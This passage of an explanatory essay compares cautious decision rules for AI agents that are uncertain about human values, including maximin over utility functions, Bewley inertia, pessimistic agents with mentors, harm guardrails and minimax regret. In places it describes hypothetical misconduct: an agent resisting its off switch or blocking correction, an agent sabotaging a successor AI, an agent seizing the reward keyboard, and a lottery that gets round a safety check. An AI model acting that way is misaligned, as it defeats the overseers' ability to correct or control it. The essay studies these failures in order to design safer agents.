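In a later paper, *Caution and Reference Effects* (2022), Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva extend the model to other goods and measure every outcome as a change from a reference point, such as what a person already owns. In their example, someone thinks a mug may be worth either $1 or $2. She will not buy one for $1.50, because it may be worth only $1. If she already owns one, she will not sell it for $1.50, because it may be worth $2. People often ask more for something they own than they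 would pay to get it, which economists call the *endowment effect*. In this example, the effect appears even though neither utility function treats losses differently from gains.

Taylor's agent would also refuse both trades, since each scores −0.5 under one of the two functions. The outcome therefore depends on the starting arrangement. Fixing zero at the status quo stops designers from accidentally biasing the choice, but it also favours whatever arrangement exists when they switch the agent on.

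A money-like yardstick might help an agent that is uncertain about values, but only for some sets of hypotheses. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues require that, under every utility function in the set, enough money can make up for the difference between any two bundles of goods. A hypothesis on which some losses cannot be compensated would violate that condition. The choice of yardstick can also bring back the problem of scale. For the earlier options (4, 1) and (2, 2), the rule picks (2, 2) if a unit of the yardstick is worth one point under both hypotheses. Tripling v2 doesn't change this, because the unit is then worth three points under v2. But if the unit is instead worth one point under v1 and a third of a point under v2, the options become (4, 3) and (2, 6) in units of the yardstick, and the rule picks the first.

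### Tossing a coin between values

Taylor notes that her agent, like Gilboa and Schmeidler's, generally violates the independence axiom. Their agent violates it because it is uncertain about probabilities. The outcomes in one of Taylor's examples show that a set of utility functions is enough to cause a violation even when every probability is known.

| Choice | v1 | v2 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
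| x1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Fair coin toss between x1 and x2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| x3 | 3 | 3 | **3** |

Maximin ranks x1 and x2 equal. By independence, mixing each half and half with x2 should leave them equal. Mixing x2 with itself gives x2, which is worth 0, but mixing x1 with x2 gives the coin toss, which is worth 2.5.

Cerreia-Vioglio (2009), in *Maxmin Expected Utility on a Subjective State Space*, argues that it can be sensible to prefer a coin toss between two options to choosing either one outright. A cautious person who chooses one option outright expects it to be the wrong choice, whereas a coin toss leaves her some chance of getting the right one. He cites a review by Camerer and Ho of twenty experiments, almost all of which found that people are not indifferent to mixing in the way independence requires. In about half of these experiments, most of the violations were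 consistent with a preference for mixtures.

*Maxmin under risk* (Maccheroni, 2002) gives the exact conditions under which a person ranks gambles by their lowest expected utility over some set of utility functions. This is the counterpart for utilities of Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem. Cerreia-Vioglio found that surprisingly few assumptions are enough for a more general pessimistic rule. A person acts as if taking the worst of many evaluations if their ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and a mixture of two equally good gambles is never worse than either. The general rule can transform each expected utility, for instance into dollars, before taking the worst, so the theorem does not remove the need to put the evaluations into common units.

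The coin also shows that the guarantee may imply little about what actually happens. Suppose one plan scores (10, −4), another scores (−4, 10), and shutting down scores (0, 0). Under maximin, the agent should shut down rather than choose either plan. But a coin toss between the plans has expected scores of (3, 3), so the agent prefers the toss to shutting down. Whichever side comes up, one of the two functions scores 4 points lower than if the agent had shut down.

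### What the agent has to be told

An agent's ignorance about the world can have the same effect as a coin toss. Suppose the agent does not know which of two equally likely universes it is in, and it could adopt a policy that changes (v1, v2) by (10, −4) in the first universe and (−4, 10) in the second. The expected gain is 3 for each function, so the policy passes Taylor's test. But if the designers know they live in the first universe, they know the policy will lower v2 by 4.

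This is why Taylor's formula conditions on O. A policy must be harmless given what people already know, and she warns that it is not enough for the agent to look harmless to someone who has forgotten all of it. The designers should therefore give the agent everything they know about their universe, but Taylor does not expect them to manage this, because nobody can write down everything in their memory. She also worries that an agent with imperfect inference might be dangerous because it could fail to draw conclusions that people have already drawn.

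The zero point is also hard to calculate. The agent must predict what would happen after it shut down, including, for example, the probability that people go on to create a friendly AI. Taylor says it is unclear what happens when the agent cannot work out all the logical consequences of what it knows. An error can undermine the guarantee, because if the agent underestimates how good the future without it would be according to v1, a policy that looks like a gain on v1 may be a loss.

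### Learning from a signal

An agent that starts without credences can still learn about values, provided it knows what evidence each hypothesis would lead it to expect. Taylor rewrites the rule so that the outcome may depend on which function is right:

choose π to maximise min over v in V of E[v(X) | O; π, v].

In her example, the agent will see a signal before choosing among x1, x2 and x3. The signal is o1 with probability 0.75 if v1 is right, and o2 with probability 0.75 if v2 is right. Without the signal, the best sure choice is x3, which scores 3 either way. With the signal, the agent can adopt the policy "choose x1 after o1 and x2 after o2". This guarantees an expected score of 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 whichever of v1 and v2 is right, so the agent prefers the policy to x3.

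Taylor compares this to frequentist statistics, in which a statistician can choose a method by how well it performs under each possible truth, without saying how likely each truth is. The signal has to be right more than 60 per cent of the time for the policy to beat x3, but the agent doesn't need to know the exact figure. If it knows only that the signal is right between 65 and 85 per cent of the time, following the signal still guarantees 3.25.

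The agent learns from the signal only because it judges the whole policy before the signal arrives. If o1 has already arrived and the designers include it in O, following the signal just means choosing x1, which scores 5 if v1 is right and 0 if v2 is right. The guaranteed score is 0, so the agent goes back to x3. The evidence still favours v1 by three to one, but the rule has no credences for that evidence to raise. An averaging agent with even starting credences would move to 0.75 in v1 and choose x1, whether the signal arrived before or after the designers switched the agent on.

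Information in O can also make a future signal useless. Suppose the signal is an overseer's answer to a question, and O includes a draft showing that she will say o1. The agent then expects o1 whichever function is right, so waiting for her answer cannot help it tell v1 from v2. In Taylor's terms, O *screens off* the signal from the utility function.

The safety guarantee requires O to contain as much as possible, but the more O contains, the less the agent can learn about values from what it sees later. Taylor saw no clear way to resolve this conflict without weakening the guarantee.

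### A favoured goal and an off switch

An agent that only protects the lowest score may not do the job its designers built it for. Taylor suggests adding a small term for a favoured utility function u, which represents that job:

choose π to maximise ε E[u(X) | O; π, u] + min over v in V of E[v(X) | O; π, v].

The number ε sets how much the agent cares about the job compared with the lowest score. If u is u1 from the running table, the agent chooses B when ε is 0.1, since B is worth 0.1 × 4 + 1 = 1.4 and C is worth 0.1 × 12 + 0 = 1.2. The choice switches to C at ε = 1/8, so when ε is 0.2 the agent chooses C, which is worth 2.4, over B, which is worth 1.8.

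The guarantee becomes weaker but does not disappear. The agent can still shut down, so it will accept a loss in the lowest score only if ε times the gain in u makes up for it. If u can rise by at most 1,000 points above its value at shutdown and ε is 0.001, no function in V can have an expected loss of more than one point.

Taylor hoped this version might also be *corrigible*, meaning it would respond when people tried to correct it or turn it off. Suppose people are less likely to press the off button if u is the right function. In the formula, u counts only in worlds where it is right, so the agent has less reason to pursue u after a press and should act more cautiously. For this to work, the agent must already regard a press as evidence against u, and O must not screen that evidence off.

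More cautious behaviour need not mean shutting down. Each function in V scores zero if the agent shuts down at the start, but while pursuing u the agent may have pushed one of them down to −2. Shutting down when someone presses the button would leave the lowest score at −2, while repairing some of the damage might raise it to −1, so an agent following the rule would carry on. Taylor thinks the repairs could be quite dangerous. A smaller ε tightens the limit on expected losses, but people who have just pressed an off button may not trust the agent to calculate those losses correctly.

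She borrowed the extra term from Stuart Armstrong, whose *Creating a satisficer* (2015) sketched an agent that would pursue a goal u while changing little else. One imaginary agent, which wants u to be high and some unknown v to be low, designs the system. Another, which wants v to be high and cares slightly about u, can veto the design. The system should then neither raise nor lower v by much, and since v could be almost anything, it should leave most of the world alone. A commenter on Taylor's proposal noted that this design was not specifically meant to respond to an off switch either, though designers could add one separately.

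### Protecting a mistake

One commenter on Taylor's proposal asked what happens if V contains a function that is wrong. People might discover the error later and build a new AI without that function. An agent that foresees this has a reason to stop them, or to tamper with the new AI so that it serves the mistaken function too.

Taylor replied that the zero point addresses much of this problem. The status quo already includes people building the later AI. If that AI would serve v1, then v1's zero point includes the benefit, and an agent that blocked the project without making up for the loss would push v1 below zero. Taylor acknowledged that this reply covers only a later AI whose utility function is in V. If people discover that they care about something V leaves out, the rule gives the agent no reason not to block the AI they build to pursue it, even though that may be when people most need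 to correct the agent.

The same commenter worried that a function with unusually low scores would take up all the agent's attention and resources. Taylor answered that setting every function to zero at the status quo mostly prevents this. She granted that some functions may be much harder to raise above zero than others, and would therefore get more of the resources.

The imbalance can be extreme. Suppose the agent has 100 units of a resource, and each unit adds either 1 point to v1 or 0.01 points to v2. To maximise the lower score, it spends about 99 units on v2 and 1 on v1, which gives each function about 0.99 points. An even split would give v1 50 points and v2 0.5 points. If the designers had written v2 on a scale a hundred times larger, the agent would have chosen the even split. The commenter suggested a rule that starts out closer to adding up the scores and approaches maximin only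 as the agent's resources grow, which would reduce the imbalance while the agent has few resources.

### Harm that no score records

Taylor had raised a more basic worry in her comments on Armstrong's design. If none of the candidate functions comes close to human values, an agent might destroy what humans value without changing any expected score. In her example, the candidates have no concept of a mind, so an agent could lobotomise everyone without changing the score under any of them.

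Armstrong thought the harm would show up indirectly. If everyone were lobotomised, a later agent maximising v would meet less human resistance and find its task much easier. In his design, the expected score of v counts what such an agent could achieve, so the lobotomy would change that score a lot. Taylor agreed that this made sense but described a way around it. An agent that can estimate each function's default score could hold a lottery over which successor takes over the world. For each function v, some tickets select a successor that maximises v, and others select one that minimises it. By adjusting the odds, the agent can keep nearly every function's expected score close to its default. Once it draws a ticket, the chosen successor takes over the world, and with high probability that successor's goal is not close to human values.

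## How does the choice of hypotheses decide between inaction and danger?

Taylor's guarantee covers only the functions in the hypothesis set, so a cautious agent's safety depends on which functions its designers include. In the running table, leaving out u3 can make the agent dangerous, while adding a fourth hypothesis, u4, which is u1 with every sign reversed, can make it useless.

| Option | u1 | u2 | u3 | u4 = −u1 | Lowest without u3 or u4 | Lowest over u1 to u3 | Lowest over all four |
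|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| A | 10 | 10 | −20 | −10 | **10** | −20 | −20 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 1 | −4 | 4 | **1** | −4 |
| C | 12 | 3 | 0 | −12 | 3 | 0 | −12 |

Without u3, maximin picks A, which loses 20 points under u3. The agent gets no warning of this loss, because A is 10 points better than the status quo under every hypothesis it has.

With u4 in the set, the agent does nothing. Choosing between options at random or searching longer for new ones would not help, because any option that gains under u1 loses the same amount under u4. The agent can act only in ways that leave the score under u1 unchanged.

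Making u4 less likely or lowering the stakes under it doesn't change the agent's choice. If the designers divide every u4 score by a thousand, B's lowest score is −0.004 and the agent still does nothing. An averaging agent that gives u4 a credence of 0.01, and shrinks its other credences to make room, would still choose A, whose average falls only from 7 to about 6.8.

### How quickly agreement runs out

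Enough ordinary disagreement can also stop an agent from acting. Suppose a random change to the world has an even chance of beating the status quo under each of n hypotheses, and the hypotheses are independent. The chance that it beats the status quo under all of them is 2⁻ⁿ, or about 1 in 1,000 for ten hypotheses and 1 in a million for twenty.

An agent can improve its odds by examining more changes. If it examines 1,000 such changes, it has a 62 per cent chance of finding at least one that passes all ten tests. But each extra hypothesis doubles the number it must examine to keep the same chance.

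Real value hypotheses are unlikely to be independent, because they all have to fit the same evidence about what people want. Suppose that for one change in five, a single coin toss settles the verdict under every hypothesis, while the verdicts on the other changes remain independent. The chance that a change passes all ten tests rises to just over 1 in 10, and adding more hypotheses hardly lowers it.

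Correlation also reduces the danger from hypotheses that the designers left out. A change that passes ten tests still has a 50 per cent chance of being harmful under an eleventh hypothesis in the independent version, compared with about 0.4 per cent in the correlated version.

So a wider search may be less safe than it seems. Demski expected plausible hypotheses to agree about familiar plans and disagree about strange ones. If that is right, an agent that finds no acceptable familiar plan and turns to strange ones moves from something like the correlated version to something like the independent one. It may well find a plan that passes every test, but it will learn much less from those tests about any hypotheses missing from the set.

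### Staying put as a rule

Some economists treat reluctance to leave the status quo as reasonable. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, drops the assumption that an agent can rank any two options. His agent prefers one option to another only if every probability distribution in its set favours it, which is nearly the test that Gilboa and colleagues call objective rationality. Bewley also assumes *inertia*, meaning that the agent leaves the status quo only for an option it prefers. He first circulated the theory in 1986, partly to explain why people who disagree so rarely bet with each other. Two of his agents will bet on an event only if one's lowest probability for it is higher than the other's highest.

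When the status quo scores zero under every hypothesis, Bewley's rule and maxmin expected utility give the same answer about whether to leave it, because an option's lowest average is above zero exactly when all its averages are. They can differ on which option to choose instead. With the earlier range of 0.05 to 0.30 for the credence in u3, A, B and C all beat the status quo. Bewley's rule excludes B, because C beats it, but allows either A or C, whereas maxmin expected utility selects C.

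The gap is wider when the status quo is itself risky, because inertia under Bewley's rule favors whatever the agent is already doing, even if that is unsafe. Suppose the agent has been pursuing A for a year and its designers now count A as the status quo. The agent would switch to C under maxmin expected utility but continue with A under Bewley's rule, because A still has a higher average than C when the credence in u3 is 0.05.

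Bewley's rule, however, requires designers to specify less. It depends only on the differences between options' scores, so adding 30 to every u3 score, which led maximin to choose A in the previous section, has no effect. If the set contains every possible credence, the scale of each hypothesis doesn't matter either, because one option then beats another only if it scores higher under every hypothesis.

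Bewley calls inertia an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but not required by it. He grants that it would be just as rational to pick a plan that cannot be ranked against the starting point. He also finds it hard to define the status quo for someone who plans a whole life in advance, and offers three definitions.

Inertia does protect the agent against a series of bad trades. Suppose the set contains every credence over u1, u2 and u3. The agent cannot rank A against B. With inertia it would keep B, but without inertia it might swap B for A. It cannot rank A against the status quo either, so it might then give up A and do nothing. That would leave it with an outcome worse than B under all three hypotheses.

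### Permission without instruction

Without inertia, Bewley's preference leads to a rule called *maximality*, associated with the statistician Peter Walley. It permits an option unless another available option has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. The philosopher Isaac Levi's stricter rule, *E-admissibility*, permits an option only if it maximizes expected utility under at least one distribution in the set.

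The next table applies the rules to the running example when the set contains every credence, including certainty in a single hypothesis.

| Rule | u1 and u2 only | u1 to u3 | u1 to u4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | A | B | Status quo |
| Bewley's rule, starting from the status quo | A or C | B | Status quo |
| Maximality | A or C | A, B or C | Anything |
| E-admissibility | A or C | A, B or C | Anything |

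Maximality and E-admissibility permit A even when u3 is in the set, because A is the best option under u2. Both rules exclude options that are worse than some alternative under every hypothesis, but they can permit an option that is excellent under one hypothesis and disastrous under another. Bewley's rule excludes A because of how A compares with the status quo. If u4 is added, an agent that follows maximality or E-admissibility can still act, but the rule no longer gives it any guidance.

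The two permissive rules can also differ. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues give an example in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* with two possible states, the first of which has a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. One option pays 1 in the first state and nothing in the second, another does the reverse, and a third pays 0.4 in both. Maxmin expected utility selects the third, since the expected payoff of either of the others could be as low as 0.25. Maximality permits all three. E-admissibility rules out the third because, at any probability in the range, one of the others has an expected payoff of at least 0.5.

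If the agent may toss a coin between the first two options, it averages 0.5 in either state, so maximality rules out the third option too. Schervish and colleagues confirm Walley's earlier result that the two rules always agree when the agent can mix its options freely and the set of distributions is closed and convex.

E-admissibility also depends on how the designers fill in the set of credences. Suppose one adviser has a credence of 0.05 in u3, another has 0.90, and both split the rest evenly between u1 and u2. A is best by the first adviser's credences and B is best by the second's, so C is not E-admissible. If the designers add all the credences in between, C becomes E-admissible, because it is best when the credence in u3 is between about 0.11 and 0.78. Kyburg and Pittarelli (2013), in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians*, give a similar example and argue that filling in a set this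 way can make an agent needlessly indecisive. Filling in the set can also add probabilities that contradict what everyone knows. If every expert thinks two events are independent, a blend of their probabilities may make the events dependent.

People disagree about whether it is a defect for a rule to leave several options open. Bewley accepts that it may look like a defect, since a theory ought to explain as much as possible, but he suspects that real decisions are often indeterminate in this way. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, considers it an advantage of permissive rules that they permit fewer options as the agent's beliefs become more definite. Maxmin expected utility usually selects a single option even when the agent knows nothing, so the selection doesn't mean that the agent has good grounds for choosing that option.

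The case against the permissive rules is that a very small disagreement can block a comparison. If an option's average ranges from −0.01 to 1,000,000, maximality permits the agent to do nothing instead, and would do so however high the upper figure was. *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) proposes a compromise between the two permissive rules, in which the decision maker sets how far a permitted option may fall short of E-admissibility. Bradley's thesis, written with climate decisions in mind, compares Levi's and Walley's rules. He calls his conclusions largely negative, because decisions under such severe uncertainty are bound to be difficult.

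A machine has to do something, so its designers must add a method of choosing among permitted options. This method may matter more than the rule does. If they use maximality over u1 to u3 and break ties by averaging with the original credences, the agent chooses A.

### Which hypotheses are plausible enough?

All these rules leave open which hypotheses belong in the set. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use credences to decide. Their agent has a large collection of *world-models*, each of which predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will receive after any sequence of actions. At each step the agent ranks the models by their current credence and takes them from the top until their combined credence exceeds a number β. It then looks for the policy π that maximises

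min over ν in M_β of V(π, ν),

where M_β is the set of models it has taken and V(π, ν) is the expected reward under model ν, with later rewards counting for less. If β is 0.95, Cohen and Hutter call the agent 95 per cent pessimistic.

The running table shows the effect of β if u4 has a credence of 0.01 and the others are scaled down proportionally, so that u1 and u2 have 0.4455 each and u3 has 0.099.

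| β | Hypotheses included | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | u1, u2 | A |
| 0.95 | u1, u2, u3 | B |
| 0.995 | u1, u2, u3, u4 | Status quo |

The agent chooses B only if β is between about 0.89 and 0.99. It ignores u3 when β is below that range, and when β is above it, the agent also considers u4 and therefore doesn't act. The range is wide here because u3 is ten times as likely as u4. If u4 were more likely than u3, the agent would add u4 first, and no value of β would lead to B.

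Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, suggests replacing the single set of probabilities with a nested family of sets, so that the decision maker uses a larger set when more is at stake. Considering every possible mix of balls in an urn may be reasonable when a billion dollars depends on the draw, but it seems too cautious for a one-dollar bet. If the running table were in thousandths of a point, an agent following this advice might use its best guess of 0.10 for u3 and choose A. With the original numbers, it might use the range from 0.05 to 0.30 and choose C.

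Uncertainty about values makes this harder, because the stakes can differ between hypotheses. A loss of 20 under u3 makes the decision important only if the agent already takes u3 into account.

### Asking a mentor

A high β could easily stop Cohen and Hutter's agent from ever trying anything new, so they give it a mentor. The mentor, which may be a person or a policy already known to be safe, can choose actions for the agent. The agent learns from these choices how the mentor tends to behave.

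To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor according to its credences. It asks if the reward the mentor would earn in that world exceeds its own guaranteed value, which is the worst-case value of its best policy, by more than a random positive margin. The agent is therefore more likely to ask when the mentor seems to offer more reward. It also asks whenever its guaranteed value is zero.

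Cohen and Hutter prove three main results, all of which assume that the true world-model and the mentor's true policy are among the candidates.

The first is that, in the long run, the agent's policy earns at least as much reward as the mentor's would, and it can earn more. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin at each step to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2. The agent ends up taking the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

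Their second result is that the probability of asking the mentor falls towards zero.

The last result concerns events that have never happened before. For any event that a program can recognise within certain limits on computing power, a high enough β makes it very likely that the agent will never cause the event unless the mentor has caused it first. The designers don't need to describe the event or even think of it.

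The proof uses a world-model that matches the true one until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. The two models make the same predictions before the event, so no evidence up to then can change their relative credence. If β is high enough, the zero-reward model stays in the set, and any plan that would cause the event straight away has a worst-case value of zero. The agent chooses a different plan if one has a worst-case value above zero, and otherwise it asks the mentor.

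The mentor can also end the agent's inaction. If the mentor causes the event and rewards keep coming, the agent can discard the zero-reward model. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards never fall below some small positive amount, which ensures that the agent's guaranteed value is zero only a finite number of times.

The level of pessimism this requires can be extreme. The probability that the agent respects the precedent is at least

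1 − (1 − β) / (c·w),

where w is the agent's starting credence in the true model and c is the zero-reward model's starting credence as a fraction of w. If both are 0.001, a 99 per cent guarantee needs a β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the agent starts with a higher credence in the truth. If this raises w to 0.5, β can be 0.999995.

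The result applies to breakthroughs as well as disasters. If nobody has ever cured a disease, an agent cautious enough for the theorem to cover that event will leave the first cure to its mentor. Once the mentor has caused something harmful, the theorem no longer rules out the agent repeating it.

The first two results hold only in the limit. Cohen and Hutter know of no general bound on how long an agent like this takes to perform well, and some environments contain traps from which no agent can recover. The agent is also an idealisation, because nobody can in practice compute its credences over a collection of models large enough to plausibly include the truth.

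### Rejecting only serious harm

Maximin lets a tiny loss under one hypothesis block a large gain under the others. An agent may avoid this by using the worst case only to screen out options that could cause serious harm, and choosing among the rest in some other way.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) develop a rule of this kind. They consider several theories of the world, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. Each theory gives an estimate of how likely an action is to cause harm. If these estimates are averaged, a high estimate from the right theory may be offset by low estimates from the others. The highest estimate, however, can never be lower than the right theory's. They therefore propose a *guardrail* that rejects an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives it a probability of harm above a threshold.

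To decide which theories are plausible enough, they rank them by credence and choose a number α. They include a theory if its credence is at least α times the total credence of that theory and all those ranked above it. With the four credences from the β table, any α above 0.01 and up to 0.10 includes u3 and excludes u4.

They prove that if α is less than δ times the starting credence in the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set at every step. While it is in the set, the highest estimate of the probability of harm from any theory in the set is never below the true probability. The result holds even if the agent's actions affect the data it sees.

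We can adapt the idea to the running table by calling any score below −5 serious harm. With u1 to u3 in the set, the guardrail rejects A, and an agent that compares the remaining options by average score chooses C. If u4 is added, the guardrail also rejects C, but B's score of −4 is acceptable, so the agent chooses B instead of doing nothing. The designers still have to choose a scale. If they had doubled the numbers in u4, B would score −8, and only the status quo would be left.

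Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. A hidden string of ten bits determined each arm's average reward, and all 1,024 possible strings were equally likely at the start. The machine exploded and ended the episode if a reward went above a certain level, so pursuing reward conflicted with safety. An episode also ended after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejected every arm.

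Over 10,000 episodes, the results depended heavily on α. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When it was close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guardrail performed about as well as one that averaged the probability of harm over all the strings. Depending on the settings, it sometimes had more explosions and less reward than the averaging guardrail, and sometimes the reverse.

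A 95 per cent guarantee requires a very small α, below about 0.00005 when there are 1,024 equally likely strings. In practice, at larger values of α, the highest estimate was at or above the true danger more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly because of the safer actions. For actions that really had an even chance of causing an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger.

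Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit excessive caution. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict that harmless actions are harmful. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor might help, as in Cohen and Hutter's design. They also list practical problems, including how an agent could find the most alarming plausible theory quickly enough and how to stop it from finding loopholes in a learned estimate of harm.

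The true theory must also be among the candidates. If it is not, and the data are independent samples from a fixed source, the agent's credence concentrates on the theories that best predict the data. Those theories may not be the most accurate about harm.

### Values that no observation can separate

Cohen and Hutter's agent can match its mentor because it sees its reward. As evidence accumulates, all the world-models in its set come to predict nearly the same outcomes, including the reward, if the agent follows its policy, so the worst-case prediction is close to the truth.

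Value hypotheses may never converge in this way. If u1 and u3 predict the same observations and differ only in the value they assign to the results, no observation can change their relative credence. Suppose u1 is right and the mentor knows it. The mentor would choose C and score 12, while the agent would keep choosing B and score 4, because u3 never leaves its set. The agent would also keep asking for help, because whenever it drew u1 and an accurate model of the mentor, it would expect the mentor to score 12, much more than its own guaranteed 1.

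Watching the mentor choose C would not settle the matter, because in Cohen and Hutter's design the mentor's choices teach the agent only how the mentor behaves. The agent's credences in the world-models depend on the observations and rewards that follow those choices. Designers could let the agent treat the choices themselves as evidence about values, but they would then have to assume something about how well the mentor's behaviour reflects those values.

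A pessimistic agent can sometimes be safer when its observations cannot distinguish between two hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter describe an agent whose reward is a number that an operator types at a keyboard. One world-model equates the reward with the number entered, and another equates it with the operators' satisfaction. The two make the same predictions as long as the operators type honestly, but under the first, the best plan may be to seize the keyboard. An averaging agent might gain from trying this, because it would learn which model was right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its set has reason not to, because the operators would presumably be unhappy, which means low reward under the second model. Cohen and Hutter make this argument informally and do not claim to have settled the question.

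Bengio and colleagues make a similar argument about harm and recorded harm. A theory that predicts harm and a theory that predicts records of harm fit the data equally well until the recording system fails. If α is small enough, both theories are very likely to stay in the set until then. The agent can then avoid being the first to tamper with the records, provided the theory of actual harm counts tampering as harmful.

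The protection here comes from a hypothesis that the evidence cannot remove, but u4 may be just as hard to remove. If no observation bears on either u3 or u4, only their starting credences can keep one in the set and the other out, and those credences depend on how the designers divide up the possibilities. Suppose the designers replace u3, which has a credence of 0.099, with ten nearly identical versions that have 0.0099 each. The agent's opinions barely change, but Cohen and Hutter's procedure now adds u4, at 0.01, before any version of u3. At a β of 0.95, the agent then does nothing instead of choosing B.

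## Which rules lie between averaging and the worst case?

Adding u4 made maximin useless, no matter how unlikely u4 was or how little was at stake under it. Averaging gave u3 so little weight that the agent accepted a loss of 20. Economists have proposed several rules between these extremes, and three of the best known pick C from the running table. C averages 6.75, a quarter of a point less than A, and never scores below the status quo. But the rules choose C for different reasons, so they can disagree if the hypotheses or options change.

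### Best case and worst case

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who later shared a Nobel prize for his work on mechanism design, proposed a rule for people whose evidence is too thin to support any probabilities. *Hurwicz's rule* scores each option by a weighted average of its lowest and highest utility:

H(a) = η × (lowest utility of a) + (1 − η) × (highest utility of a).

The weight η runs from 0 to 1 and measures how pessimistic the agent is. At η = 1 the rule becomes maximin. With equal weights, the rule picks C.

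| Option | Lowest | Highest | H at η = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | −20 | 10 | −5 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| C | 0 | 12 | **6** |

C ranks first when η is below 8/9, and B ranks first when η is above it. The rule never selects A at any weight, because C has both a higher maximum and a higher minimum than A. The agent would reject A even if its credence in u3 were one in a million.

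The rule also ignores every score between the extremes. An option that scores (12, 12, 0) under u1, u2 and u3 ties with C, at (12, 3, 0), although it scores nine points higher under u2. The blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* explains how Hurwicz, later working with Kenneth Arrow, derived this feature from conditions that seem harmless. The agent's preferences must be transitive, and an option that scores at least as high as another under every hypothesis must rank at least as high. The ranking must not depend on which hypothesis gives which score. Merging two hypotheses must not change how the agent ranks a pair of options if each option scores the same under both hypotheses.

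The options (12, 12, 0) and (0, 0, 12) each score the same under u1 and u2, so we can merge those hypotheses, which leaves (12, 0) and (0, 12). These are the same scores in a different order, so the agent must be indifferent. It must also be indifferent between (0, 0, 12) and (12, 0, 0), which again differ only in order. So (12, 12, 0) ties with (12, 0, 0), and C, which lies between them, ties with both. If we also require the agent to prefer an option that is better under one hypothesis and no worse under the others, the conditions contradict each other.

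The merging condition is still attractive. Cohen and Hutter's procedure ended in inaction when the designers split u3 into ten near-copies, but the split would hardly affect an agent that looks only at the highest and lowest scores. A commenter on the post thought the theorem showed what goes wrong without probabilities, since an agent that refuses to assign them has no principled way to weight the middle cases.

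### Regret

Another rule compares each option with what the agent could have had. An option's *regret* under a hypothesis is its shortfall from the best available option:

regret(a, uᵢ) = (highest uᵢ of any available option) − uᵢ(a).

An agent using *minimax regret* chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. In the running table, the highest available scores are 12 under u1, 10 under u2 and 1 under u3.

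| Option | Regret under u1 | Regret under u2 | Regret under u3 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 12 | 10 | 1 | 12 |
| A | 2 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| C | 0 | 7 | 1 | **7** |

The agent picks C. Adding 30 to every u3 score made A the choice under maximin, but it changes nothing here because regret depends only on differences between scores. The designers therefore don't need a common zero, but they still need a common scale. If they multiplied u3 by ten, C's largest regret would rise to 10 and the agent would pick B.

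Regret also includes what an agent gives up by doing nothing. If the set also contains u4, the exact opposite of u1, the largest regrets are 12 for the status quo, 21 for A, 8 for B and 12 for C. A minimax regret agent picks B because its largest regret is the smallest, while a maximin agent would do nothing.

The drawback is that an option nobody chooses can affect the ranking of the others. Suppose a new option D scores 0 under u1, 14 under u2 and −20 under u3. D raises the best available score under u2 from 10 to 14, so every other option's regret under u2 grows by 4.

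| Option | Largest regret without D | Largest regret with D |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 12 | 14 |
| A | 21 | 21 |
| B | 8 | **10** |
| C | **7** | 11 |
| D | – | 21 |

D is a poor option and the agent does not take it, but its presence changes the agent's choice from C to B. Adding an option can even bring back the paralysis. Suppose u4 is in the set and, instead of D, the agent has a purely destructive option that scores −30 under u1, u2 and u3 and 30 under u4. The status quo then has the lowest maximum regret, at 30, compared with 34 for B and at least 40 for everything else. Designers who use this rule therefore have to decide which options count as available as well as which hypotheses to include.

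That decision is harder when options disappear over time. If D is available in the morning and gone by the afternoon, an agent that counts only the options still open will plan on B and then switch to C, even though it has learned nothing. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, prove that an agent that receives no new information avoids such reversals if it keeps counting the options it has lost. In their example, a student has two days to prepare for an exam. She keeps putting off studying if she compares only the plans still open to her, but not if she also counts those she has given up. When new information does arrive, the agent must still count lost options, and its beliefs must also meet a further condition. One way to meet it resembles the rectangularity that Epstein and Schneider required.

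An agent with rough credences can use *minimax expected regret*, which means choosing the option whose highest average regret over a set of distributions is lowest. Suppose the credence in u3 ranges from 0.05 to 0.30, as before, and the remaining credence is split evenly. C's highest average regret is then about 3.4, B's is about 6.7, A's is 7 and the status quo's is 10.5, so the agent chooses C.

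Halpern and Leung give each distribution a weight that represents how well it seems to capture the truth. They explain the benefit with a coin whose chance of heads is somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75. If the agent updates each distribution separately, it learns nothing about the next toss from a hundred earlier ones, because the tosses are independent under each distribution. If the agent also updates the weights, the distributions that predicted the tosses well gain weight relative to the others.

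### A curve instead of a cut-off

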